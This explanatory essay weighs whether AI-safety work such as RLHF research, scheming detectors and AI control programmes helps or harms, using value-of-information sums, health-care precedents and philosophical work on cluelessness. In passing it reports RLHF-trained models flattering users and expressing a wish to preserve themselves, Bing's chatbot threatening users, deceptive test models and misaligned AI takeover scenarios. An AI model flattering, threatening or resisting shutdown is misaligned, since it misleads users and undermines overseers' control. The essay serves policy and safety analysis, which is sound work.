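Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers concerned about AI safety did much of the early work on it. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 led to a surge of interest and investment in AI. People still disagree about whether the research did more good than harm.

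In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe involve training a model on people's judgements of its actions. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so few were interested in the deeper problem that people can't always tell when an action is bad. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study how it fails and develop methods that improve on it.

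Christiano thought the harm was small, because others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more useful, and training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also argued that slowing progress at that stage was less useful than it seems, because companies would later have caught up in a rush, and because most useful safety work will happen when AI is closer to being dangerous. Christiano was judging his own career, so he had an interest in concluding that the harm was small.

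A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of it. No leading laboratory except Anthropic, which had many of the same people, had set up its own version of the method. This made it harder to believe that someone else would have done so just as soon.

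Christiano and the critic came close on some of the numbers. Once the critic explained that total investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano was probably willing to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected the new money to go more directly towards building very capable AI. The critic was more worried that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other and would make regulation harder. Another commenter suggested that big companies might support regulation to hold back smaller rivals, and that sudden public alarm could help it pass. So people could agree that ChatGPT had drawn in more companies and still disagree about whether that was bad.

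Ambiguous evidence emerged soon afterwards. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose public misbehaviour Guest and colleagues saw as a possible benefit, seemed to have been trained without RLHF. The critic took its failure as a sign that RLHF had been essential to a usable product. That conclusion relied on an outsider's guess about Bing's training, and Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways, including its use of web searches that users could manipulate.

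*Compendium of problems with RLHF* raises different objections to the method. It cites evidence that larger models trained with RLHF flatter their users and express a desire to preserve themselves, and it objects that the method rewards what people find convincing instead of what is true. These are reasons to think that RLHF does not solve the alignment problem, but they are also the kind of thing Christiano hoped researchers would learn from building it.

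He conceded that one argument against the work's value was fairly compelling. He had expected more advanced methods to start working on models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need, so researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked better with small models. The larger question remains unsettled, and Schmied's 2026 estimate for the whole field was a personal judgement.

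#### Why an experiment can't settle it

Part of the dispute is easy to test. A laboratory could train one copy of a model with RLHF and another on examples of good conversations, then give both to users. That would show how much RLHF adds to a product, a question Christiano and the critic both treated as important.

The other parts depend on what would have happened without the research. To measure its net effect, someone would have to compare our world with one in which Christiano's team had worked on something else, and see when another laboratory developed RLHF, how much less money went into AI and what researchers failed to learn in the meantime. In the heart trial, 743 people on a placebo showed what would have happened without the drugs. We have no other world to compare with ours, so we can't know whether the research helped overall.

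Better estimates of the acceleration wouldn't be enough to tell whether RLHF research helped, either. Suppose what researchers learned from it was worth three extra weeks of preparation for dangerous AI. Then the research helped if it brought that AI one week closer, but did harm if it brought it eight weeks closer. If the knowledge was worth ten weeks, the research helped in both cases. Nobody has measured how many weeks the knowledge was worth, and the catastrophe that the preparation is meant to prevent may be decades away or never come.

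### What makes the sign measurable

The cases differ in how soon a result arrives, what researchers can compare it with and how close their measure is to the effect they care about:

| Case | Time to a result | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs | Ten months on average | Patients on a placebo | Deaths |
| "Scared Straight" film | Three months | None | Staying out of trouble |
| Penalty on reasoning | One training run | A similar run where the penalty could not see the reasoning | Mentions of shortcuts, checked against the solutions |
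| Review of an agent's steps | One task | Steps that went ahead unreviewed | Success on the task |
| RLHF research | Years or decades | None | No agreed measure of its effect on risk |

To inform a decision, a test needs a comparison group, a measure of the outcome that matters, and a result before the decision is made. The documentary had quick feedback and a sensible measure, but no comparison group for the teenagers. The 1983 flecainide study produced an answer within a day, but it would have been misleading even with thousands of patients because it measured heartbeats instead of deaths. Even a perfect trial can't help the person deciding if it finishes after the decision, though it may help the next person.

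The AI experiments that had all three features measured what a model did, not how a company responds to a reassuring result or whether a rival speeds up. Several of the backfire pathways on a funder's list depend on those reactions. An experiment on a training method may establish the largest part of its net effect within weeks, but for a research programme or a law, most of the uncertainty can be about effects that such an experiment doesn't measure.

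## Deciding whether to wait, scale in stages or scale now

Even a good experiment takes time, and the intervention it tests may have less effect by the time the result arrives. The loss from delay is the share of the intervention's effect that the funder gives up by starting later.

Take the study of the 70/30 programme that is right 80% of the time. Acting on its result is worth an average of 50 units if the delay costs nothing. If the delay loses a share c of the effect, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − c). Scaling now is worth 40, so waiting is better when

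50 × (1 − c) > 40

which means that c must be below 20%. With a 10% loss, waiting is worth 45 units and the funder should wait. With a 30% loss it is worth 35, and they should scale now.

The funder multiplies the whole 50 by (1 − c) because starting late reduces both the harm and the good. If it reduced only the good, the break-even loss would fall from 20% to about 18%. Paying for the study also lowers the break-even loss. At the earlier rate of 5 units per $1 million, a $400,000 study uses up 2 units, which lowers the 20% to 16%, so the funder should wait only if the delay loses less than that.

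More accurate studies justify longer delays:

| How often the study is right | Value if the result came at once | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 43% |
| 90% | 60 | 33% |
| 80% | 50 | 20% |
| 75% | 45 | 11% |
| 70% | 40 | 0% |

A better study may not be worth a longer wait. Suppose each year of delay loses 10% of the remaining effect, and the funder can have the 80% study in one year or the 90% study in three. After the delay, the 80% study gives 50 × 0.9, or 45 units, and the 90% study gives 60 × 0.73, or about 44.

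### How much a year is worth

How much an AI safety programme loses by waiting depends heavily on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the programme would have the same effect each year until some date, after which it can make no difference. A one-year delay loses 10% of the total effect if that date is ten years away, and 25% if it is four years away.

A funder who is unsure of the date should average the losses from waiting across the possible dates. Suppose the date is equally likely to be 2.5 or 10 years away, and the programme's total effect is the same in either case. The delay loses 40% or 10% of that effect, an average of 25%, so waiting is worth 37.5 units and the funder should scale now. Using the average date of 6.25 years would give a loss of only 16% and wrongly lead the funder to wait.

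The opportunity to act can also disappear altogether, for example because a legislature turns to other issues or another funder commits everyone to a rival approach. A 20% chance of that happening during the year reduces the expected effect by as much as a certain loss of 20%.

### Studying the programme while it runs

The funder can scale the programme now, study it as it runs and stop if the result is bad. Suppose the first year produces 10% of the programme's effect, so a year's delay would lose that 10%.

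During that year, the funder gets 10% of the programme's expected value of 40, which is 4 units. The other 90% of the effect comes after the result. If stopping prevents all of it, the funder is in the same position as one who waited and gets 0.9 × 50, or 45 units, for a total of 49.

Stopping may not prevent everything, though. Let k be the share of the remaining effect that continues after the funder stops. The study's value of 10 units comes entirely from stopping after bad results. Since 90% of the effect is still to come, stopping could save up to 9 units, and a share k of that saving is out of reach:

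Value of starting now = 49 − 9k

Starting now is worth 49 − 9k and waiting is worth 45, so starting now is better when k is below about 44%. If stopping undoes nothing, k is 100% and starting now is worth 40, the same as scaling without a study.

The break-even point changes with the cost of delay:

| Share of the effect lost in a year's delay | Value of waiting | Value of starting now | Start now if k is below |
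|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 49.9 − 9.9k | 4% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 49.5 − 9.5k | 21% |
| 10% | 45 | 49 − 9k | 44% |
| 20% | 40 | 48 − 8k | 100% |

When delay does little harm, only a programme that the funder can almost completely undo is worth starting early. A company can stop using a training method on its next model, so k may be small. The value of k is higher for a law, and close to 100% for a published research result that also makes AI more capable, because other laboratories can keep using it.

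A small version brings less benefit and less lock-in. Let s be its size in the first year as a share of full scale. If k doesn't depend on size, the value is 45 + s × (4 − 9k). This either rises or falls steadily as s increases, so a half-size programme is never the best choice.

Scaling in stages becomes worthwhile when a large programme is harder to undo than a small one. Suppose k equals s, so that a full-scale programme is permanent and one at a fifth of full scale is 80% reversible. The value of scaling in stages is then 45 + 4s − 9s², which peaks at 45.4 units when s is about 22%. That is only slightly better than waiting. But if nobody can learn anything without running the programme, the funder's alternative is to scale blindly, which is worth 40 units. Starting small is then worth 5.4 units more, provided the small programme is large enough to give an equally accurate result.

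### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. If the funder learned nothing in the meantime, waiting a year would reduce 40 units to 36. Because they will see the study, waiting is worth 45. The option value is the difference between 45 and 36, or 9 units, which is more than the 4 units lost to the delay. A funder who starts now keeps those 4 units but gives up a share k of the 9.

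Two papers from 1974 set out the idea. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a developer who could build on wild land now or later. Building is permanent, but land left alone can still be built on after people learn more about its value. They showed that even a developer who cares only about the average result should not approve a permanent project just because its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Someone who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average and ignores the prospect of learning will choose the irreversible option too often.

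Whether this argument favors caution depends on which choice is hard to reverse. A law on large computing clusters may be hard to undo once it is scaled, but so may the effects of leaving the clusters unregulated while companies build them. The funder has to count both, including the permanent effects of acting in k and the permanent effects of waiting in the cost of delay.

### Four verdicts from health care

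Health services face this choice whenever a promising treatment arrives with weak evidence. Claxton, Palmer, Longworth and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, set out a sequence of assessments that ends in one of four verdicts. A health service can approve the treatment, approve it while research continues, pay for it only for patients who take part in research, or reject it. The same verdicts fit the 70/30 programme when a year's delay loses 10% of its effect:

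| Verdict | What the funder does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Scales now without a study | 40 |
| Approve with research | Scales now, studies and stops after a bad result | 49 − 9k |
| Only in research | Waits for the study before scaling | 45 |
| Reject | Drops the programme | 0 |

For simplicity, the table leaves out any effects of the research itself. Plain approval makes sense only when the study would cost more than it adds, because approval with research is at least as good if the study is free. Rejection is right when the programme is expected to do harm and research wouldn't change that enough to justify its cost.

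Claxton and colleagues show that "only in research" can be the correct verdict on a treatment that already looks worth its cost, if approving the treatment would commit money that the health service can't recover. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, a University of York case study for Britain's Research Excellence Framework, gives the further reason that widespread use can make the necessary research harder to do. Once every patient can have a drug, few will join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

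This can be enough to justify waiting even when a programme is completely reversible. Suppose scaling the 70/30 programme now would give researchers a worse comparison group, so the study would be right 75% of the time instead of 80%. Starting now would then be worth 4 + 0.9 × 45, or 44.5 units, slightly less than waiting. AI safety programmes can easily have this problem. If every leading laboratory adopts a training method in the same month, researchers have no similar untreated models to compare with.

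Rejecting an intervention can also prevent learning about it. Rothery and colleagues (2017) point out that when a health service rejects a medical device, nobody uses it, so nobody finds out how well it performs. Surgeons improve with practice, so a device may look worse in its first trial than it would later. A campaign or a new regulator may also improve with practice, and a funder who drops it after one poor year could be judging it on its inexperience.

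### Whether evidence comes with time or with use

Economists have recently used similar reasoning to work out how fast society should adopt AI. Their models cover AI itself, not efforts to make it safer, but a regulator deciding how fast AI may spread and a funder deciding how fast to scale a safety programme both risk harm they may be unable to reverse. The economists recommend different speeds largely because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

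*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that doesn't know whether a new technology will lead to a disaster but learns more as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If a disaster does happen, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. The best course in the model is to start with the least dangerous industries and add others as confidence grows.

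The resulting pace of adoption can be very slow. In the main example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. When it does, half the industries that have adopted the technology can't abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

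Much of that slowness comes from assuming that danger would take an average of 20 years to become apparent. If the average were two years, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 years in the 2.6% case. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the numbers are hugely uncertain.

They also assume that society learns just as quickly if nobody uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2025) drops that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. (Gans is a different economist from Gan, who modelled computing power.) His model has two periods, and people can discover harm only through use. The more widely they use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second.

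Suppose AI brings 1 unit of benefit per period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 3 units of damage per period. If society can't learn whether AI is harmful, it shouldn't use it, because the expected result is 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2 units per period. But suppose society would find out after one period of full use. If AI isn't harmful, which has a 60% chance, society gains another unit in the second period, worth 0.9 today if later benefits count 10% less. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.34 units, so society should adopt AI at once and abandon it if it turns out to be harmful.

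If society can't abandon AI after adopting it, partial use is often best. With a 30% chance of harm, a regulator who expected to learn nothing would allow full use, while one who expected to learn from use should begin at 59% of full scale. With a 35% chance, the first regulator would forbid AI and the second should begin at 46%. At 40%, the experiment is no longer worth its risk. So when the choice is permanent, the chance to learn leads an optimistic regulator to allow less use at first and a moderately pessimistic one to allow more.

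The same holds for the programme that does 300 units of harm when it fails. Its expected value is −20, so running it for a year loses 2 units on average. If researchers can study it without running it, waiting for the 80% study is worth 34.2 units, and starting now is worth 32.2 at best. But if running it is the only way to learn, the alternative is to drop it, which is worth 0, so starting early is worthwhile as long as k is below about 62%.

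Gans calls learning without use "lab learning" and thinks it works well for products such as drugs, where the process in the laboratory resembles the one outside. It is less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A school might find in its first term with AI that pupils stop doing their own work, but need several years to find out whether they learn more in the end. Of the pathways listed for the detector of scheming AI, the blind spot can be studied well in a laboratory, but a company's overconfidence may appear only after it has come to rely on the detector.

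Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Some side effects become visible only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed, so neither a long laboratory study nor a quick rollout would reveal them. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far a company may scale at each date. The regulator can raise the cap as good news arrives.

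Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for leaving the company free to go slower because it is keener to scale than society is. It may ignore some of the damage, or keep an outsized share of the gains. If even this company prefers to hold back, it has probably learned something that would make society want to hold back too. The regulator therefore benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to ask for it. They also prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case result across the different ways the company might learn and how biased it might be. They leave open who should set the limit, where to set it, and how to enforce it.

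| Model | Source of evidence | Recommended pace |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Slow at first, then faster if nothing goes wrong |
| Gans | Use | Full scale if people can reverse it, often partial scale if they can't |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | Up to a cap that moves with the evidence |

To use the table, a funder can ask what produces evidence about the particular programme. For a training method, most of the evidence may come from experiments that take weeks, so there is little reason to scale before running them. Evidence about a public campaign comes mainly from campaigning, so a funder who paused without running a pilot would lose time and learn very little.

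Several of these economists recommend small trials. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system or test it in a sandbox (a restricted trial), and then use the results to release or withdraw it. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing.

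### The evidence dilemma

Governments disagree about how much evidence they need before they regulate AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear. A government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious danger.

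An early rule can go wrong even when it was made carefully, as one of their examples shows. Some governments regulate AI systems whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make a system more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which the threshold doesn't count. Major laws typically take years to pass, so a government may be unable to correct the rule before it misses systems it was meant to cover.

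One side of the dispute wants strong evidence before acting. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Even people who are very worried about AI have some reason to favour this position, since a law that backfires can be as hard to repeal as one that works.

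In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding evidence first can stop people from collecting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court. A government may therefore never get this evidence if it only waits for it.

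They also note that a good record can mislead when the feared event is rare and sudden. The shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every launch had a 10% chance of being fatal, nine successes in a row would occur 39% of the time, so they were weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between limits on what developers may do with AI, which they call substantive regulation, and requirements for how developers do it, which they call process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to hurry with requirements that produce information. They list 15 such requirements, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, letting outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and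 the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI.

We can use the earlier sums to value such a requirement. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 unit and makes the 80% study of the 70/30 programme possible, while any study done without the rule would be right only 70% of the time. The government would then scale the programme now if there were no rule, for an expected gain of 40 units, but would wait if there were one, for an expected gain of 45 − 1 = 44.

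Each side accepts part of the other's case. The academics whom Casper and colleagues criticise most closely asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, which roughly means policy with a high k. Casper and colleagues, in turn, accept that limited understanding can justify delaying bans. The two sides still disagree about whether information requirements commit a government to so little. Casper and colleagues consider the objection that these requirements would lead to stricter rules later, and answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people. That is a fair answer about future laws, but it doesn't address the chance that a reporting system itself becomes permanent or that completed assessments falsely reassure people, and Casper and colleagues don't estimate either effect.

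A request for more research can also be a way to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues recount how tobacco and fossil fuel interests used such requests for this purpose. Some people who call for evidence about AI have money invested in it, though that doesn't make them wrong. A government can test the request by asking what result would persuade the person to accept regulation. Someone who can't name one is asking only for a delay. The government can also ask when the study would produce that result and how often the study would be right.

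*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, says that scientific progress is not enough to manage AI risks and may not be the main bottleneck. Some kinds of incident may persist even though established practices could prevent them. When a safeguard is cheap, reversible and already known to work, a government that waits for another study only delays the benefits.

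### How a trial becomes permanent

The case for starting early assumes that the funder will be able to stop and will do so. Both become less likely as a programme grows. In 1980 David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology*, which *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) cites in a discussion of AI and international law. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't see what needs changing. By the time they can see it, control has become "costly and difficult".

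Part of the lock-in is practical. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools rely on language models, removing them may be impossible even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Alternatives are also neglected when everyone uses the same approach. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor and the industry then kept using it, although other designs might have been safer and more efficient. A funder who puts all the money for detecting scheming AI into one detector could discover its blind spot and find that no one has been working on anything else.

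The rest of the lock-in comes from people. A pilot hires staff, and its partners and beneficiaries start to depend on it. Its managers usually know the most about it, so they end up writing the evaluation. Illinois passed its law on prison tours 21 years after the New Jersey trial pointed to harm.

A funder's reluctance to stop a programme has the same effect on the calculation as technical irreversibility. Suppose stopping the 70/30 programme would undo 90% of the remaining effect, so that k is 10%, far below the break-even point of 44%. If there is only a 60% chance that the funder would stop after bad news, they can expect to undo only 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the remaining effect. The effective k is then 46%, which is above the break-even point, so they should wait. Refusing to start a programme is usually easier than closing one, so reluctance is less of a problem if the funder waits.

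Money spent on making a programme easier to stop can therefore be worth as much as money spent on studying it. If a funder could lower k from 60% to 30%, their best choice would change from waiting, worth 45 units, to starting now, worth 46.3. At 5 units per $1 million, they could pay up to $260,000 for that reduction. They might use fixed-term contracts, keep a rival approach going with a small grant, or introduce the programme in different places at different times. If they choose the order at random, the places still waiting also serve as a comparison group.

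### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule sets out, before the programme begins, what result will end it. A useful rule specifies the measure, the level that triggers a stop, the review date, who decides and what they must then shut down. "We will monitor the results closely" specifies none of these. Under one possible rule for the detector of scheming AI, outside testers would build 50 deceptive models that the developers had never seen. If the detector missed more than ten of them by the end of the first year, the company would stop relying on it and the funder would end the grant.

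The funder should close the programme if its probability of success falls below break-even, which is 50% when the possible good and harm are equal and 75% when the harm would be three times the good. In the second case, a funder who is 70% confident of success after a review has reason to close the programme. The funder should count only the effects that stopping can still change, which excludes money already spent and harm already done.

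Frequent reviews catch harm sooner but produce more false alarms if the funder reacts to the first bad sign. Suppose a programme has no effect, and researchers use a test that wrongly signals an effect 5% of the time. If they apply it at five equally spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false signal is about 14%. Medical trials therefore require stronger evidence at each early review. A funder who acts when a probability crosses a threshold, and who updates that probability correctly on all the data so far, doesn't need that correction but does need a reasonable prior.

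If a trigger for stopping is ambiguous, people will argue about whether it has been met just when they need to act. A threshold like Anthropic's early warning for automated research can prompt a discussion, but it isn't enough to decide whether to stop.

A rule also has to be one that the regulator will still be willing to follow when the time comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe several ways in which a regulator's promise can fail. A company that doubts the promise may change its behaviour to influence what the regulator does next. The regulator may learn enough to rule out the cases for which it designed the policy, and then prefer a different policy. Once the technology has reached a high level, the regulator may also have nothing to gain by following through. In their model, when technology advances in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the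 best worst-case result and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon.

The model leaves out the elections and lobbying that real regulators face, so the proof doesn't show that a speed limit would last. It does suggest setting limits that still make sense to the person enforcing them, instead of threatening a penalty nobody will want to impose. A funder can do the same by releasing money one stage at a time. The programme then ends unless the review supports expanding it, so its managers have to make the case for continuing.

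## Telling whether more study could settle the sign

A funder who waits for a study, or plans to stop after a bad result, is relying on evidence to show whether the programme helps or harms. For some programmes, no study could show that in time to matter. Ordinary unpredictability is easy to mistake for this problem, but every action has consequences that nobody can foresee, and most of them give no reason to doubt a decision.

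### Unpredictable effects that balance out

Greaves's 2016 philosophy paper *Cluelessness* gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her changes the timing of her day, the helper's day and the day of everyone they delay or hurry along. A difference of a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises which egg, so different children are born, and everything those children do is also a consequence of the help. These effects don't fade with time or cancel out. If each were like a coin toss worth one unit of good or harm, the total after a million tosses would be about 800 units away from zero on average. Nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping her makes history go better overall.

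Greaves argues that this doesn't matter to the choice. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two stories should get equal probabilities, so they cancel in the expected value even though the actual effects won't cancel.

The same goes for a funder. Suppose the 70/30 programme also has unforeseeable effects that are equally likely to do 10,000 units of good or of harm. The chance that the world ends up better is now only 50%, but the programme's expected value is still 40. Knowing all the effects in advance would be worth 4,980 units, but no one can know them. A study that showed only whether the programme does the intended 100 units of good or 100 units of harm instead would still be worth 30, so the funder can ignore the unforeseeable effects.

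This reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Many philosophers reject the principle because it can lead to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red could be one half, if the options are red and not red, or lower, if each colour is a separate option. Greaves accepts that the general principle is false but thinks some restricted version must be true, since people depend on one when they interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between these balanced cases and harder ones fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

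### When serious reasons point both ways

In the harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of one action would tend to be much better than those of the other. There are also reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the children whose lives the nets save, but saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Nothing requires us to treat these arguments as equally strong, because they aren't mirror images of each other like the two stories about the dictator. Karnofsky described AI similarly in an interview reproduced in *Quotes*. He found too many considerations pointing in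 opposite directions, including the possibility that alignment keeps unsophisticated humans in charge forever when better reasoners could have taken over.

Suppose the 70/30 programme also affects who governs in the long run, and that this effect would be worth either plus or minus 1,000 units. If the two are equally likely, the programme's expected value is still 40. If the good effect has a probability of 55%, the expected value is 140, and if it has a probability of 45%, the expected value is −60. The expected value is negative whenever that probability is below 48%. A funder who has only conflicting arguments to go on will find it hard to tell whether the probability is above or below 48%.

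Greaves is unsure what follows, but suggests that a rational person might simply settle on a probability and act on it. She also points out that everyday choices have the same three features, such as which job to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine. Most people make these choices without feeling paralysed, so either the anxiety about charity is excessive or something other than the three features explains it. It therefore remains open whether complex cluelessness rules out a verdict.

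### The unawareness argument

In the forum essay *Cluelessness* (not Greaves's paper), DiGiovanni (2026) answers that it does rule one out, at least for people who act for impartial reasons. Impartial reasons count everyone affected, however distant in space or time. The argument has three premises.

The first is about what justifies choosing action A over action B. We have to expect that a wiser version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A a higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems sensible. Critics object that people always have to choose something, so any two actions can be compared. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason to choose A.

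The second premise is that if our picture of the consequences is crude enough, we have no grounds for expecting the wiser verdict to favour A, favour B or be a tie. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves 1% of that to people. To put a single value on that description, we have to decide how likely each version is. DiGiovanni considers giving 80% to the first version and 20% to the second, and the reverse. If the evidence doesn't favour either set of weights, choosing between them is arbitrary.

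DiGiovanni therefore gives an action a range of expected values, with one value for each reasonable set of weights. If every probability from 45% to 55% is reasonable for the long-run effect of the 70/30 programme, its expected value runs from −60 to 140. One action is better than another only if it is better under every reasonable set of weights, so running this programme is neither better nor worse than dropping it. The two options aren't equally good either. If they were, 5 extra units of benefit would make the programme better, but here they only move the range to between −55 and 145, which still includes negative values. One action can still be better than another when their ranges overlap. For example, running the same programme at a lower cost is better under every set of weights.

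This second premise also excludes best guesses. Some critics think our intuitions are at least slightly better than chance, as forecasters' guesses about world politics are, and that this is enough to rank any two actions. DiGiovanni accepts the forecasting record as weak evidence, but sees no clear way to weigh it against the possibility that intuitions about the far future also follow our biases.

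The third premise is that our understanding of any two actions really is this crude once we count all their consequences. Part of the reason is unawareness. People haven't thought of some possible consequences, and have thought of others only in outline. DiGiovanni doesn't think the ones they haven't thought of cancel out like the stories about the dictator, because each discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered. For example, someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems might realise that public sympathy could help a misaligned AI take over. They should then probably become more pessimistic about the possibilities they still haven't thought of, but it is unclear by how much. People who like to act may mostly notice reasons to act, while unusually cautious people notice the dangers.

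#### The case of AI control

DiGiovanni's main example is work on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from disempowering people even if the systems are misaligned. DiGiovanni sorts futures by who ends up permanently in charge: rogue AI systems, relatively benevolent people, relatively malevolent people, or anything else. DiGiovanni guesses that the work could change the chance of rogue AI taking charge by −2 to +1 percentage points. The work might succeed, but it could also make companies complacent or draw people away from better projects. For relatively benevolent people taking charge, the guess is a change of −0.5 to +1 percentage points.

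Suppose only a future run by benevolent people has any value, and that it is worth 10,000 units. The programme then has an expected value between −50 and 100. If we also count the other futures, we face more uncertainties, such as whether a civilisation run by people would be better than one run by AI, and whether the programme could make a great-power war more likely.

DiGiovanni acknowledges choosing the numbers freely, and argues that nothing justifies narrower ranges. The example therefore shows how the sign could be indeterminate, but leaves open whether the ranges have to include harm. DiGiovanni also quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who think that no reasonable set of beliefs would put the benefit of reducing AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. They disagree about which beliefs are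 reasonable, and neither side has a way to measure that.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Everyday decisions also have unforeseen consequences, yet nobody concludes that we are clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that in familiar matters we either understand the mechanisms well or have often succeeded before, so any reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same verdict. Jim Buhler objects in *The Train to Arbitraryland* that it is unclear how well we must understand a problem before we can trust our best guess. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* adds that, even for difficult questions, it is far too early to assume that no amount of careful investigation could support a reasonable judgement.

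A government that cares about its citizens over the next 20 years is making a smaller claim than an altruist who cares about all of the future, so it needs less precision to support that claim. It still faces some of the same difficulty, because DiGiovanni thinks the arrival of AI far more capable than people would be too unfamiliar for our intuitions to be reliable, even if it happened soon.

### Three reasons why the sign might stay unknown

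If a funder can't tell whether a programme helps, the reason matters. In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), an online question-and-answer session, Ben West asked DiGiovanni to choose between three explanations.

There are three possible reasons why we can't tell whether an intervention helps or harms. Nobody may have developed the right theory yet, for instance of how movements that try to shape a powerful technology tend to turn out. It may be impossible to check such a theory, because we never observe the value of the far future, and a theory that is right about the next few years may be wrong about the long run. Or we may be unable to learn the facts that decide the sign, so even a well-tested theory would leave them out.

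DiGiovanni answered that it was mostly the missing theory, while staying open to something like the other two. In principle, people could stop being clueless by gathering enough information and reasoning about it well enough, without observing the far future. But a theory would have to cover an enormously complicated web of causes and still be simple enough to use. DiGiovanni doubted that even a theory as good as 20th-century economics would be enough. Advanced AI might succeed, unless some of the information is inaccessible, such as facts about parts of reality with no causal connection to ours.

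The answer gives little reason to wait. Suppose the funder of the 70/30 programme thinks there is a 5% chance that a theory revealing the programme's sign will be developed within ten years. If each year of delay loses 10% of the remaining effect, 35% is left after ten years. Waiting is then worth 0.35 × (0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 40), or about 14.5 units, compared with 40 for scaling now. A follower of DiGiovanni would reject the exact 70%, but replacing it with a range wouldn't bring the theory any sooner. Research on the theory could still be worth funding, because it would serve many programmes, including ones nobody has proposed yet.

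If the obstacle is that nobody can check a theory, more data about the near future won't remove it unless researchers can show that success there carries over to the more distant future. DiGiovanni suggests starting by comparing forecasting methods across fields in which people have discovered crucial considerations rarely, sometimes and often, to see which methods stay accurate as such discoveries become more frequent. A method that failed as soon as these discoveries became common would be a poor guide to a world transformed by AI. One that stayed accurate would deserve somewhat more trust, though none of these fields would be as unfamiliar as that world.

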